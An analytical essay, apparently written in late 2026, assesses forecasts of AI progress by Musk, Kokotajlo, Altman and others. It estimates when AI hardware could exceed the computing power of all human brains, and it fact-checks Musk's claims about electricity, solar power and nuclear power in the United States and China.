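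The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025 benchmarks, some of which overestimated progress while others underestimated it. AI improved faster than the combined forecast on Cybench, which tests hacking. Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because he had expected faster progress.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

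### Who changed their minds in 2026?

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. He kept 2027 until early 2025, then moved it later in steps, reaching December 2030 by January 2026. Newspapers reported that he had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world, and the AI Futures Project complained that they had misstated both his old view and his new one.

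Kokotajlo and his colleagues then reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

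They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is roughly even odds of meeting Musk's outer deadline under the demanding reading 3. In January, Lifland's median had been seven years after that deadline.

Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. By the same measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario had predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

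The model gave only a 4% chance to what then happened. That may just have been bad luck, but its authors were right to suspect the model. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. The new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate, which readers can't check. If the true speed-up was near the low end of METR's range, there would have been much less to explain.

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much. Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). These delays are too short to explain a miss in 2027, but longer ones would make the forecast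 very hard to score.

It is harder to tell when Altman changed his mind. He said in September 2026 that a short path to superintelligence now seemed possible, which he hadn't thought a year before. But in June 2025 he had written in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started". In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that "in another couple of years" AI might well make discoveries that people could not make on their own, which he would call superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). And in July 2026 he was already saying that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

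Sam Altman's statements don't fit into one timetable. The early Navier–Stokes proof could plausibly have made him more confident in September, but he had used equally dramatic language before it. One of his dated forecasts has held up well. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that systems capable of "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026.

Hassabis also shortened his forecast later in 2026, from the five to 10 years he gave in January to two to three years. He still disagrees with Musk about the end of 2026, but his new range begins not far from the latest date Musk gave.

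### Narrow progress and general ability

Altman expected AI to advance more slowly in mathematics than it did and to change the economy faster than it has. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought AI would soon transform the software industry. In August 2026 he admitted that companies and people change their habits more slowly than he had expected, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language summary, *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He gave the example that he has Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but still opens his email and copies and pastes text as he has for 20 years.

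Marcus was right to doubt Musk's date of 2025 for AI smarter than any one person. But Häggström recalls that in September 2024, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis, which it did 26 months later.

Hassabis described the pattern of 2026 better than anyone else at Davos. He said that programming and mathematics would be easier to automate because someone can check the output, that natural science would take longer because it needs experiments, and that thinking of the right question is much harder than answering it. Kapoor and colleagues found something close to this at the end of the year. But a listener who remembered only his words "nowhere near" would have been as surprised by the Riemann proof as everyone else.

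LeCun's forecast has held up in 2026, but only because it is about general ability. He explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy", which gave readers no reason to expect that the models would soon solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century. He has been right so far about robots, which he offered as evidence of what the models lack.

A proof in November is therefore evidence for fast progress, and poor research judgment is evidence for slow progress, but neither makes every forecast on its side correct. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level ability looks good if judges consider only mathematics, but much weaker if they require that ability in several sciences.

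### Why a repeated forecast comes true once

Two hypothetical forecasters estimate every January the chance that a particular AI milestone will arrive that year. One always says 90% and the other 10%. The milestone arrives in the tenth year.

| | Nine years without it | The year it arrives | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.81 each | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Always 10% | 0.01 each | 0.81 | 0.09 |

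In the tenth year the first forecaster looks brilliant and the second looks foolish, but the second has by far the better score over the decade. If the milestone arrived at all, the first was bound to be right eventually, even without any knowledge of AI.

Musk's forecasts since 2024 have been rather like the first person's. If AI smarter than any human arrives in 2027, people will quote his Davos forecast, and few will mention the one he made for 2025. He would deserve credit for the 2027 deadline, but a fair score would also count his earlier misses.

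A crowd can produce the same effect without anyone repeating themselves, because when thousands of people guess, somebody will be right. After the Riemann proof, a reader of Aaronson's blog commented that he had predicted it "again and again" and had bet a penny that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. He may have had good reasons, but one correct prediction by one commenter is little evidence that he did.

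Keeping to a fixed date is riskier than always saying "next year", because the date gets closer and eventually passes. Kokotajlo held to 2027 for about two years before giving it up. If AI that outperforms top experts arrives in 2027, his forecasts from 2022 and November 2026 will look very good, and the forecast he held when Musk spoke at Davos will have been about three years too late.

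## Could AI be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031?

This part of Musk's forecast is even harder to test than the claim that AI would be smarter than any human, because nobody has measured the intelligence of humanity as a whole. "All of humanity collectively" could mean eight billion minds added together, or it could mean what people achieve through universities, companies and governments, which is a very different standard.

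*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

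### What it would mean to outdo everyone

In the simplest sense of Musk's phrase, AI would pass humanity when the world's computers did more thinking per second than the world's people. This total capacity depends on both speed and numbers, so a thousand programs working at human pace have the same capacity as one program working a thousand times faster. But capacity doesn't guarantee results, since eight billion people who had never met would have as much capacity as the real population but would have no science.

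A second meaning of "smarter than all of humanity" is that AI would get better results than all human institutions working together. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would meet this standard. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, its performance across many very general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and the world's scientists, taken together, are one such system.

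It is difficult to compare AI's results with those of human institutions, because the institutions already use AI and will use more of it by 2031. Mathematics in 2026 gives some idea of how AI might overtake an institution. In six months, AI and the people using it resolved more of the 100 most-discussed open problems than mathematicians had in the three decades before 2026. Few other fields have a list of problems that allows such a comparison.

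The third meaning is a mind of a higher kind. No number of chimpanzees could prove a theorem, and an AI with a similar advantage over people could outdo all of humanity while running on very few chips. Nothing from 2026 clearly fits this description. People shortened the Riemann proof within a week and began to explain it, which suggests that humans can understand its ideas.

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI's "sentient compute" would exceed that of all humans within five years, which is a claim about capacity. DailyAI took him to mean that AI would beat "machine-augmented human collective thinking", which is harder because people would still have their computers. At Davos he said "smarter", which fits results better than capacity. But the only argument he has given for a date of this kind is about hardware.

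### The hardware argument

In the 2024 interview, according to DailyAI, Musk told Nicolai Tangen that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. The human population grows by about 1% a year. If AI hardware keeps multiplying, its total must eventually pass that of all human brains, and the time this takes is:

t = ln(N × b ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

N is the number of people, b is the computing power of one brain, C is the computing power of all installed AI chips, and g is the factor by which C grows each year. The gap, N × b ÷ C, is the ratio of humanity's total computing power to AI's. It shrinks by a factor of g each year, so it closes after log(N × b ÷ C) ÷ log(g) years.

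The least certain input is b. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. This is an estimate of what would be enough, so the same tasks might need less.

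The number of chips is better known. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The world therefore had about 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. An H100 can do at most nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and about half that with 16-bit numbers. At the 16-bit rate, C is about 2 × 10^22 and one H100 matches one brain, so the world's AI chips matched about 20 million brains, compared with a population of 8.2 billion people.

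The total roughly tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so g is 3:

t = ln(8.2 × 10^9 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^22)) ÷ ln(3) = ln(410) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.5 years

If we count from the end of 2025, AI hardware would pass humanity in mid-2031, within the period Musk gave at Davos. That agreement is partly luck, as changing the inputs one at a time shows.

| Input changed | Years from the end of 2025 | AI hardware passes all brains |
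|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | Mid-2031 |
| b is 100 times higher (10^17) | 9.7 | Autumn 2035 |
| b is 100 times lower (10^13) | 1.3 | Spring 2027 |
| g is 10, Musk's figure | 2.6 | Summer 2028 |
| g is 4.6 | 3.9 | End of 2029 |
| g is 2.6 | 6.3 | Spring 2032 |

The two alternative values of b are not extreme. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough to replicate learning and the ordinary electrical signalling between neurons. That range alone spreads the date over more than eight years.

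The last two growth rates come from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Its capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, because that also depends on how quickly chips move data to and from memory and to each other. The 2.6-fold rate is the comparable one here, because C also counts operations. It puts the date a few months after Musk's period, although counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would make the date nearly nine months earlier.

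Tenfold growth was an overestimate. According to Epoch AI, the new capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the computing power developers used to train notable models, a different measure, grew only four- to fivefold a year from 2010.

Musk's growth rate doesn't fit his own date either, because combined with Carlsmith's estimate it implies an earlier one. Growing tenfold a year for five years multiplies capacity by 100,000. To pass humanity only at the end of that period, AI would have needed the capacity of about 82,000 people in April 2024, or 82,000 H100s if a brain does 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023.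 Musk may have assumed that a brain does far more than 10^15 operations a second, or he may have picked a round number.

### The electricity it would take

If one H100 matches one brain, matching all of humanity would take 8.2 billion H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 8.2 billion would need about 8.9 terawatts, while the world's power stations generate roughly 3.5 terawatts on average. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At its 1.6 kilowatts each, the total would be nearly 13 terawatts.

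Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year while their power use doubled annually, so efficiency improved by a quarter each year. Over five and a half years, that rate would raise efficiency 3.4-fold and cut the power requirement from 8.9 terawatts to 2.6. OpenAI's efficiency improved faster, by about a third a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate worldwide, the requirement would fall to about 1.8 terawatts.

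So AI would still need between half and three quarters of all the electricity the world now generates. If it got a tenth of the world's electricity, or 350 gigawatts, it could match 13 to 19% of humanity by mid-2031. Human brains are far more efficient, running on about 20 watts each, so all of them together use less than 200 gigawatts.

The electricity test is much less of a problem if Carlsmith's estimate is 100 times too high, because AI would then need 89 gigawatts even without better chips, or about 2.5% of world generation. If the estimate is 100 times too low, AI would need hundreds of terawatts before efficiency gains, which no plausible building programme could supply by 2035.

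Musk plans to get around the limit by putting the chips in orbit. In February 2026, he predicted that in five years he would be launching more AI into space every year than the cumulative total on Earth, Fortune reported. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes him putting the amount at "a few hundred gigawatts per year". At 300 gigawatts a year, launching 2.6 terawatts would take almost nine years, so even if he meets that target, orbit can't supply most of the missing power by the end of 2031.

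### Why operations are not intelligence

A chip's abilities depend on its software. It can perform 10^15 operations a second while running a weather model or a chatbot that makes things up. By the brain calculation, AI companies' chips had the computing power of 20 million human brains at the end of 2025, but there was no visible sign of 20 million extra workers. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't address how hard it is to write the right software.

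The hardware total also overstates what AI is doing at any moment. Epoch AI counts chips that suppliers have delivered, including some that don't yet have a data centre, and rates each chip at its theoretical maximum speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this "an imperfect proxy". The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's total. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year for research and training, not for answering its billion or so users.

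Adding up human brains has a similar weakness. Most people never work on the same problem, and when people do, they get in each other's way. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person thinking ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

In the discussion below the guide, a reader called PhilGoetz wrote that important advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much. By his unpublished figures, extra scientists added almost nothing. Another reader thought a simpler explanation was that early scientists had made the easy discoveries. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and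 won a Nobel Prize, and each later one was harder.

Both explanations imply that adding millions of AI researchers would bring less than proportional returns. But if PhilGoetz is right that poor organisation is the cause, humanity's collective intelligence is also far below the sum of its parts, and AI could exceed it with much less hardware than the formula requires. Unlike people, programs can share memories and copy skills to one another immediately. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, though, so a million of them may be less capable as a group than a million different people.

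Better algorithms could also make the date earlier. If software improvements cut the operations AI needs for the same work to a third each year, the growth rate in the formula would triple from 3 to 9. The gap would then close in 2.7 years instead of 5.5, in the autumn of 2028. The electricity needed would fall by the same factor each year.

Gains of that size are realistic for work AI can already do. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. But making a model cheaper to run doesn't enable it to do work that no model can do yet, such as work that requires better research judgment.

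A test based on the work AI does would avoid some of these problems. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* examines how much energy it would take for AI to do the work of various fractions of the global workforce. Musk could restate his forecast as the fraction of that work AI will be able to do, and judges could check it without knowing anything about neurons.

### AI that improves AI

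The case for an early date rests mainly on AI speeding up its own development, in the loop that Dario Amodei described at Davos.

Suppose that better software counts as extra hardware. Closing a 410-fold gap takes 8.7 doublings, and at threefold annual growth each doubling takes 7.6 months, which gives the original 5.5 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 3.8 years, or autumn 2029. If each takes 10% more, it rises to 8.1 years, or early 2034. People who expect a rapid take-off think the doublings will get shorter because the researchers keep improving, while sceptics think they will get longer because the remaining problems are harder.

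The evidence from 2026 favours acceleration for now. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the score was above the earlier trend, and that the trend itself had steepened in late 2024. They add that AI's help with research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score is a single data point.

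In a runaway process, faster research produces models that speed up research again, so a pace that doubles once and then stays constant doesn't qualify. A few months of data can't show whether the speedup will repeat, and METR's estimate covers only one company.

Experiments are one reason to expect a limit. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to training its finished models or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A company that added 10,000 AI researchers without buying chips would have 10,000 more researchers waiting for the same machines. If AI makes a share s of the research process k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

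1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose researchers spend 70% of their time thinking and programming, and 30% waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, research as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Even if AI does them instantly, research goes only 3.3 times faster.

AI could raise that limit by choosing better experiments or getting the same answer from smaller ones. But the agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at choosing experiments.

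Chip supply is another limit, and it may start to matter before Musk's date. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total grew. If the five leading developers all quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using every AI chip on Earth by autumn 2028. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. Companies' capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up production much further would require "dramatic economic changes".

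AI could help design better chips and factories, but people would still have to build the factories. The writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. *Superintelligence 6*, the next instalment of the reading guide, summarizes his argument. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. This objection is weaker against Musk, who did not say at Davos that one company's AI would have to do it alone.

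Institutions matter most if "smarter" means better results. An AI could design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials, a regulator's decision and a factory could then take years. By 2031 it might design better drugs than all the world's drug researchers and still have few of them approved. Musk's forecast would then be wrong if judged by approved drugs, but might be right if judged by the designs.

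Governments or companies could also slow the loop on purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones would make little difference. If a new model arrived every six months and each wait stopped all progress, ten waits would add less than five months to a five-year route. Three-month waits would add two and a half years, moving the end of that route from 2031 to 2033 or 2034. But the date when hardware passes the total for human brains would hardly change, because chip factories would keep running during the waits.

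## Why did Musk call electricity the limit on AI, and are his figures right?

At Davos, Musk predicted that companies would soon make more AI chips than they could switch on. He gave the reasoning in a couple of sentences, which can be spelled out as follows:

1. The output of AI chips is growing exponentially.
2. Each chip needs power, and chips are becoming more efficient more slowly than their total computing power is growing.
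3. The supply of electricity is growing by 3 or 4% a year.
4. So the chips will at some point need more electricity than anyone can supply.

Musk skipped step 2, but Epoch AI's figures support it. If computing power triples each year and the work done per watt improves by a quarter, the chips' demand for power grows 2.4-fold a year. If both trends last, that demand must overtake an electricity supply growing by 4% a year. But the argument doesn't establish when, and Musk's date, "maybe even later this year", depends on a premise he didn't mention.

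Musk's comparison of two growth rates predicts an early shortage only if new data centres have to run on the electricity added to the grid, while everyone else keeps what they already use. A rough calculation for the United States illustrates this. The world's AI chips needed about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025, using OpenAI's figure of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI has estimated that about three quarters of the computing power in AI supercomputers is in the United States, which would make the American share about 16.5 gigawatts. If that grows 2.4-fold in 2026, it rises by 23 gigawatts. That is more than the 17 or so gigawatts the whole American grid would gain at 3.5% growth, but less than 5% of the grid's average of 490 gigawatts.

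On these numbers, the chips would need more extra electricity in 2026 than the grid would add, as Musk said. Even if computing power grew only 2.6-fold, they would need about 18 extra gigawatts, which is still slightly too much. But this assumes that AI companies can use only newly added electricity. If they could take electricity from other users, they would not run out until early 2030, about four years later, when they would be using all of it.

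Neither version is realistic. Electric cars and new factories also need part of the grid's growth, so the shortage would come sooner. But AI companies can pay more than most customers, and power companies build enough plants for the hottest afternoons, so many stand idle at other times. A data centre that cut its use on those afternoons could run on the spare capacity for the rest of the year. It could also run its own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

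The growth rate of the supply can also change. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*, reports that the Trump administration and 13 state governors wanted PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest grid, to hold an auction. Technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts and so pay for new power plants. Plants take years to build, so the auction couldn't have helped in 2026, but over five years it could make the growth figure of "three, four percent" out of date.

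Chip output would also fall if power ran short. Companies that couldn't get power would stop ordering chips before they had warehouses full of them, so a severe power shortage might lower Nvidia's sales instead of creating the pile of unused chips that Musk described.

### The same warning in 2024

Musk had made this argument before. At the end of February 2024, he told a Bosch technology conference in Berlin by video that the shortage of AI chips was giving way to a shortage of step-down transformers, which reduce the high voltage of power lines to a level that equipment can use. He expected electricity itself to run short next, in 2025.

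So his date for the electricity shortage moved from 2025 to 2026 or soon after, and both times he put it about a year ahead. His dates for AI smarter than any human have moved in much the same way.

Musk's claim about transformers is better supported. *Assessing Elon Musk's massive 100 GW solar ambitions* (Zientara, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that a new factory in the United States has to wait two years or more for this kind of equipment. But "electricity" is too simple a name for the problem, because a region can have plenty of generating capacity and still be unable to deliver power to a particular building if it lacks a transformer, a power line or permission to connect.

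### Which of his numbers hold up?

Musk was speaking from memory at Davos, and most of his American figures were good. His figures for China were much too high.

| What Musk said | Better figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US uses 500 gigawatts on average | About 490 | Right |
| Electricity supply grows by 3 or 4% a year at most | About 3% in the US in 2024 | Right for the US |
| China can make 1,500 gigawatts of solar panels a year | 1,156 at the end of 2024 | Probably somewhat high |
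| China installs over 1,000 gigawatts of solar a year | About 277 in 2024 and 315 in 2025 | More than three times too high |
| That gives about 250 gigawatts of steady power | About 44 | Nearly six times too high |
| China is building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power | 30 to 40 | About three times too high |
| A 100-mile square of solar could power the US | About 520 gigawatts on average | Right, before storage and losses |
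| A panel yields five times as much energy in space | About 4.5 to 5.4 times | Right for a sunny site |

According to the US Energy Information Administration, American power stations generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 490 gigawatts. That was about 3% more than in 2023.

Musk's claim that China adds "over 1,000 gigawatts" of solar power a year is the mistake that most affects his argument, because he used China to show what the United States was failing to do. China's National Energy Administration reported about 277 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2024 and about 315 in 2025. The country's total at the end of 2025 was about 1,200 gigawatts. Rogelberg gives a similar total from the research group Global Energy Monitor, 1,118 gigawatts, which includes projects that aren't yet running. Musk probably confused the total with the amount added in a year.

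Manufacturing data also rule his figure out. Chinese factories made 627 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency count that Zientara quotes, so China couldn't have installed 1,000 even if it had kept them all. Musk's figure for what those factories could make is more plausible. Their capacity was 1,156 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and had been growing by nearly 200 a year, so it might have reached 1,350 by the time he spoke.

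Musk assumed a capacity factor of 20 to 25% to convert the panels' maximum output into steady power. Applied to the 315 gigawatts China actually added in 2025, this gives 63 to 79 gigawatts, or 13 to 16% of American use rather than half. But 20 to 25% is typical of sunny parts of the United States. China's large solar plants had a capacity factor of about 14% in 2024, equivalent to running at full output for about 1,211 of the year's 8,760 hours. Many are in cloudier places, and grid operators sometimes disconnect panels when they have more power than they can use. At 14%, the panels added in 2025 yield about 44 gigawatts, or 9% of American use.

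At China's capacity factor, the United States would need 1,750 gigawatts of solar panels, nearly 50% more than China has ever installed, to meet half of its electricity use.

His broader point about China still holds after the correction. In one year China added more solar capacity than the 238 gigawatts Global Energy Monitor lists for the entire United States, including planned projects. China's electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, hardly more than the rate Musk called "negligible" elsewhere. But China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so 5% came to about 500 terawatt-hours, or 57 gigawatts of steady power. American output grew by about 15 gigawatts in 2024.

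Solar panels supplied only part of that growth. Coal still generates more than half of China's electricity and solar about a tenth, though Rogelberg writes that China relies primarily on solar. Musk called solar "by far the biggest source of energy", but he went on to talk about the sun's share of the solar system's mass, so he may have meant energy in the universe rather than on the Chinese grid.

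**China's nuclear power.** Musk said that China was building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power "as we speak". According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the reactors under construction there had a combined capacity of 30 to 40 gigawatts. In spring 2025 China's nuclear industry association counted about 113 gigawatts, but that included reactors already running and others approved but not yet under construction. As with solar, Musk seems to have remembered a total and described it as current construction.

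Nuclear plants run most of the time, with a capacity factor of around 90%. So 35 gigawatts of reactors would produce about 32 gigawatts of steady power, not far below the 44 from 315 gigawatts of solar panels. Comparing maximum outputs makes solar look nine times as large.

### A square of panels 100 miles on each side

A square of this size covers about 25,900 square kilometres. Solar farms leave gaps between the rows so that the panels don't shade each other, and they need roads, so suppose that panels cover 40% of the land. Manufacturers rate panels in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. At an efficiency of 20%, each square metre of panel yields 200 watts at most, and in the desert the capacity factor is about 25%:

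25.9 billion m² × 0.4 × 200 W × 0.25 ≈ 518 gigawatts

That is slightly more than average American use, so Musk's square is the right size. He suggested "a small corner" of Utah, though the square would cover about an eighth of the state. He acknowledged that nobody would want to put it all in one place.

But the difficult part is supplying power at night, which the average doesn't show. If the country had to run on batteries for 14 hours a day at 490 gigawatts, it would need about 6,900 gigawatt-hours of storage. SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, puts the country's capacity to make battery cells at 53.2 gigawatt-hours. If that is a year's output, the factories would need about 130 years to make that much storage. The square's panels would take less time, about 28 years, because they total about 2,070 gigawatts and American factories can assemble 74.1 gigawatts a year.

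Batteries and long power lines also lose some electricity. If 55% of the electricity passed through batteries that lose 15%, and the lines lost another 5%, the square would have to be about 105 miles on each side. Lower output in winter has a larger effect. If December output were two thirds of the yearly average, a square large enough to meet demand in December would need sides of about 128 miles, and much of its summer output would go to waste.

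The power would then have to be delivered to Chicago and New York. A large direct-current line carries about three gigawatts, so the average load would require more than 160 lines, and the load on a hot afternoon would require considerably more. American companies have spent a decade or longer getting permission for a single such line.

Musk's calculation therefore refutes the claim that solar power needs too much land, but it omits most of the cost of running a country on solar power. AI companies have a smaller problem, since a data centre can be built next to its own panels and burn gas on dark days.

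### Cheaper panels from abroad

Musk warned of a shortage within months, but all of his remedies would take years. The quickest was to import more Chinese panels, which he said American tariffs had made uneconomic. Rogelberg reports that in May 2025 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 3,500% on solar equipment from four South-East Asian countries. She also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that solar tariffs had raised energy costs, slowed the spread of solar power and reduced installation jobs.

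American policy then moved further from what he wanted. An older set of import restrictions expired in February 2026, but in August President Trump signed a broader replacement. Reuters' *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026) describes minimum import prices and a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the purified raw material of both chips and most solar panels. The rules took effect on 4 December. The minimum prices are $0.38 per watt for finished panels and $0.22 for solar cells, the parts that turn light into electricity, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026). For most countries, the 15% tariff applies in addition to the minimum prices and can be added to older duties.

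An AI data centre that needs one gigawatt around the clock would need about four gigawatts of solar panels at a capacity factor of 25%. Those panels would cost $1.5 billion at $0.38 per watt, compared with $400 million at ten cents, roughly what Chinese factories were charging in 2025. The extra $1.1 billion is a lot for a power company, but a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, mostly for chips, so its owner could easily afford the higher price. Musk was right that tariffs hold back American solar power in general, but they do little to explain a shortage of electricity for AI.

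Cai (2026), in *Polysilicon and the Merits of Trade Measures as Industrial Policy*, argues that the new rules are unlikely to achieve even their own aim of rebuilding American production unless the government also offers incentives at home and works with other countries on a market outside China.

### American factories for 100 gigawatts a year

Musk's second remedy was for Tesla and SpaceX to make the panels themselves, each working towards 100 gigawatts a year by about January 2029. These figures are also for maximum output. At a capacity factor of 25%, a year's production from both companies would supply an average of 50 gigawatts, about a tenth of American electricity use. That would more than cover the 23 gigawatts of extra AI demand calculated above, but not for long if that demand kept multiplying by 2.4.

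Tesla's plant in Buffalo, New York, can make around 300 megawatts of panels a year, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. A megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt, so Tesla would have to increase its output more than 300-fold.

Zientara worked out what 100 gigawatts a year would require:

| Requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Machines for making cells | $3.5 billion |
| Machines for assembling panels | $1.3 billion |
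| Floor space | 43 million square feet, over four times Tesla's largest US site |
| Workers | About 22,000 |
| Electricity connection | About 1.2 gigawatts |

The last row is awkward for a plan meant to relieve an electricity shortage, because the factories would need as large a power connection as a very big AI data centre. But making the cells takes only about 75 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity, which a panel in a sunny place generates in less than two weeks.

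Zientara still thought the plan might be possible. China added nearly 200 gigawatts of panel-making capacity a year between 2021 and 2024, and Tesla got its car factory in Austin fully ready for production within two years. Tesla also had the money, with $44.1 billion in cash and investments. He worried more about the supply of machines and materials. Most of the machines come from China, and American plants could supply only enough polysilicon for about 17 gigawatts of panels a year.

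Tesla made some progress on solar manufacturing during 2026. On 31 March China's Ministry of Commerce approved exports of solar manufacturing equipment to Tesla and SpaceX, according to PVTIME's *Tesla Advances 100GW Solar Goal with Texas Factory*. Cirrone (2026) reported in *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant* that Tesla filed plans in August for a $10.1 billion panel factory near Houston, which it intends to build by 2028 and have operating by 2029. By October, Fort Bend County had approved four agreements that could give the project up to 35 years of tax breaks, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks*.

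In November Tesla applied for another tax break, this time for a $3.1 billion polysilicon plant on the Texas coast. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030*, quotes the accounting firm EY, which said in its analysis for the application that Tesla would not build the plant in Texas without the tax break. Companies that want tax breaks have an incentive to say this. Still, the 2030 target is a year later than Musk's three-year timeline allowed, and he had promised to build the whole supply chain. A factory operating in 2029 could also be making far less than 100 gigawatts.

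More panel factories might not bring more solar power. SEIA says American factories can already assemble 170% of the panels the country is expected to need in 2026, which puts demand at about 44 gigawatts. Tesla and SpaceX together would add capacity for more than four times that demand. American manufacturers are short of cells and polysilicon, and their customers are short of grid connections.

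### Sunlight in orbit

Musk's most ambitious remedy was to move the data centres into space. The fivefold gain in solar energy that he claimed for it is easy to check. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, or 36% more than the 1,000 watts at which manufacturers rate panels. A satellite can also follow the line between day and night on Earth, where it is in sunlight nearly all the time. Compared with a ground panel that has a capacity factor of 25%, the gain is:

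1.36 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 5.4

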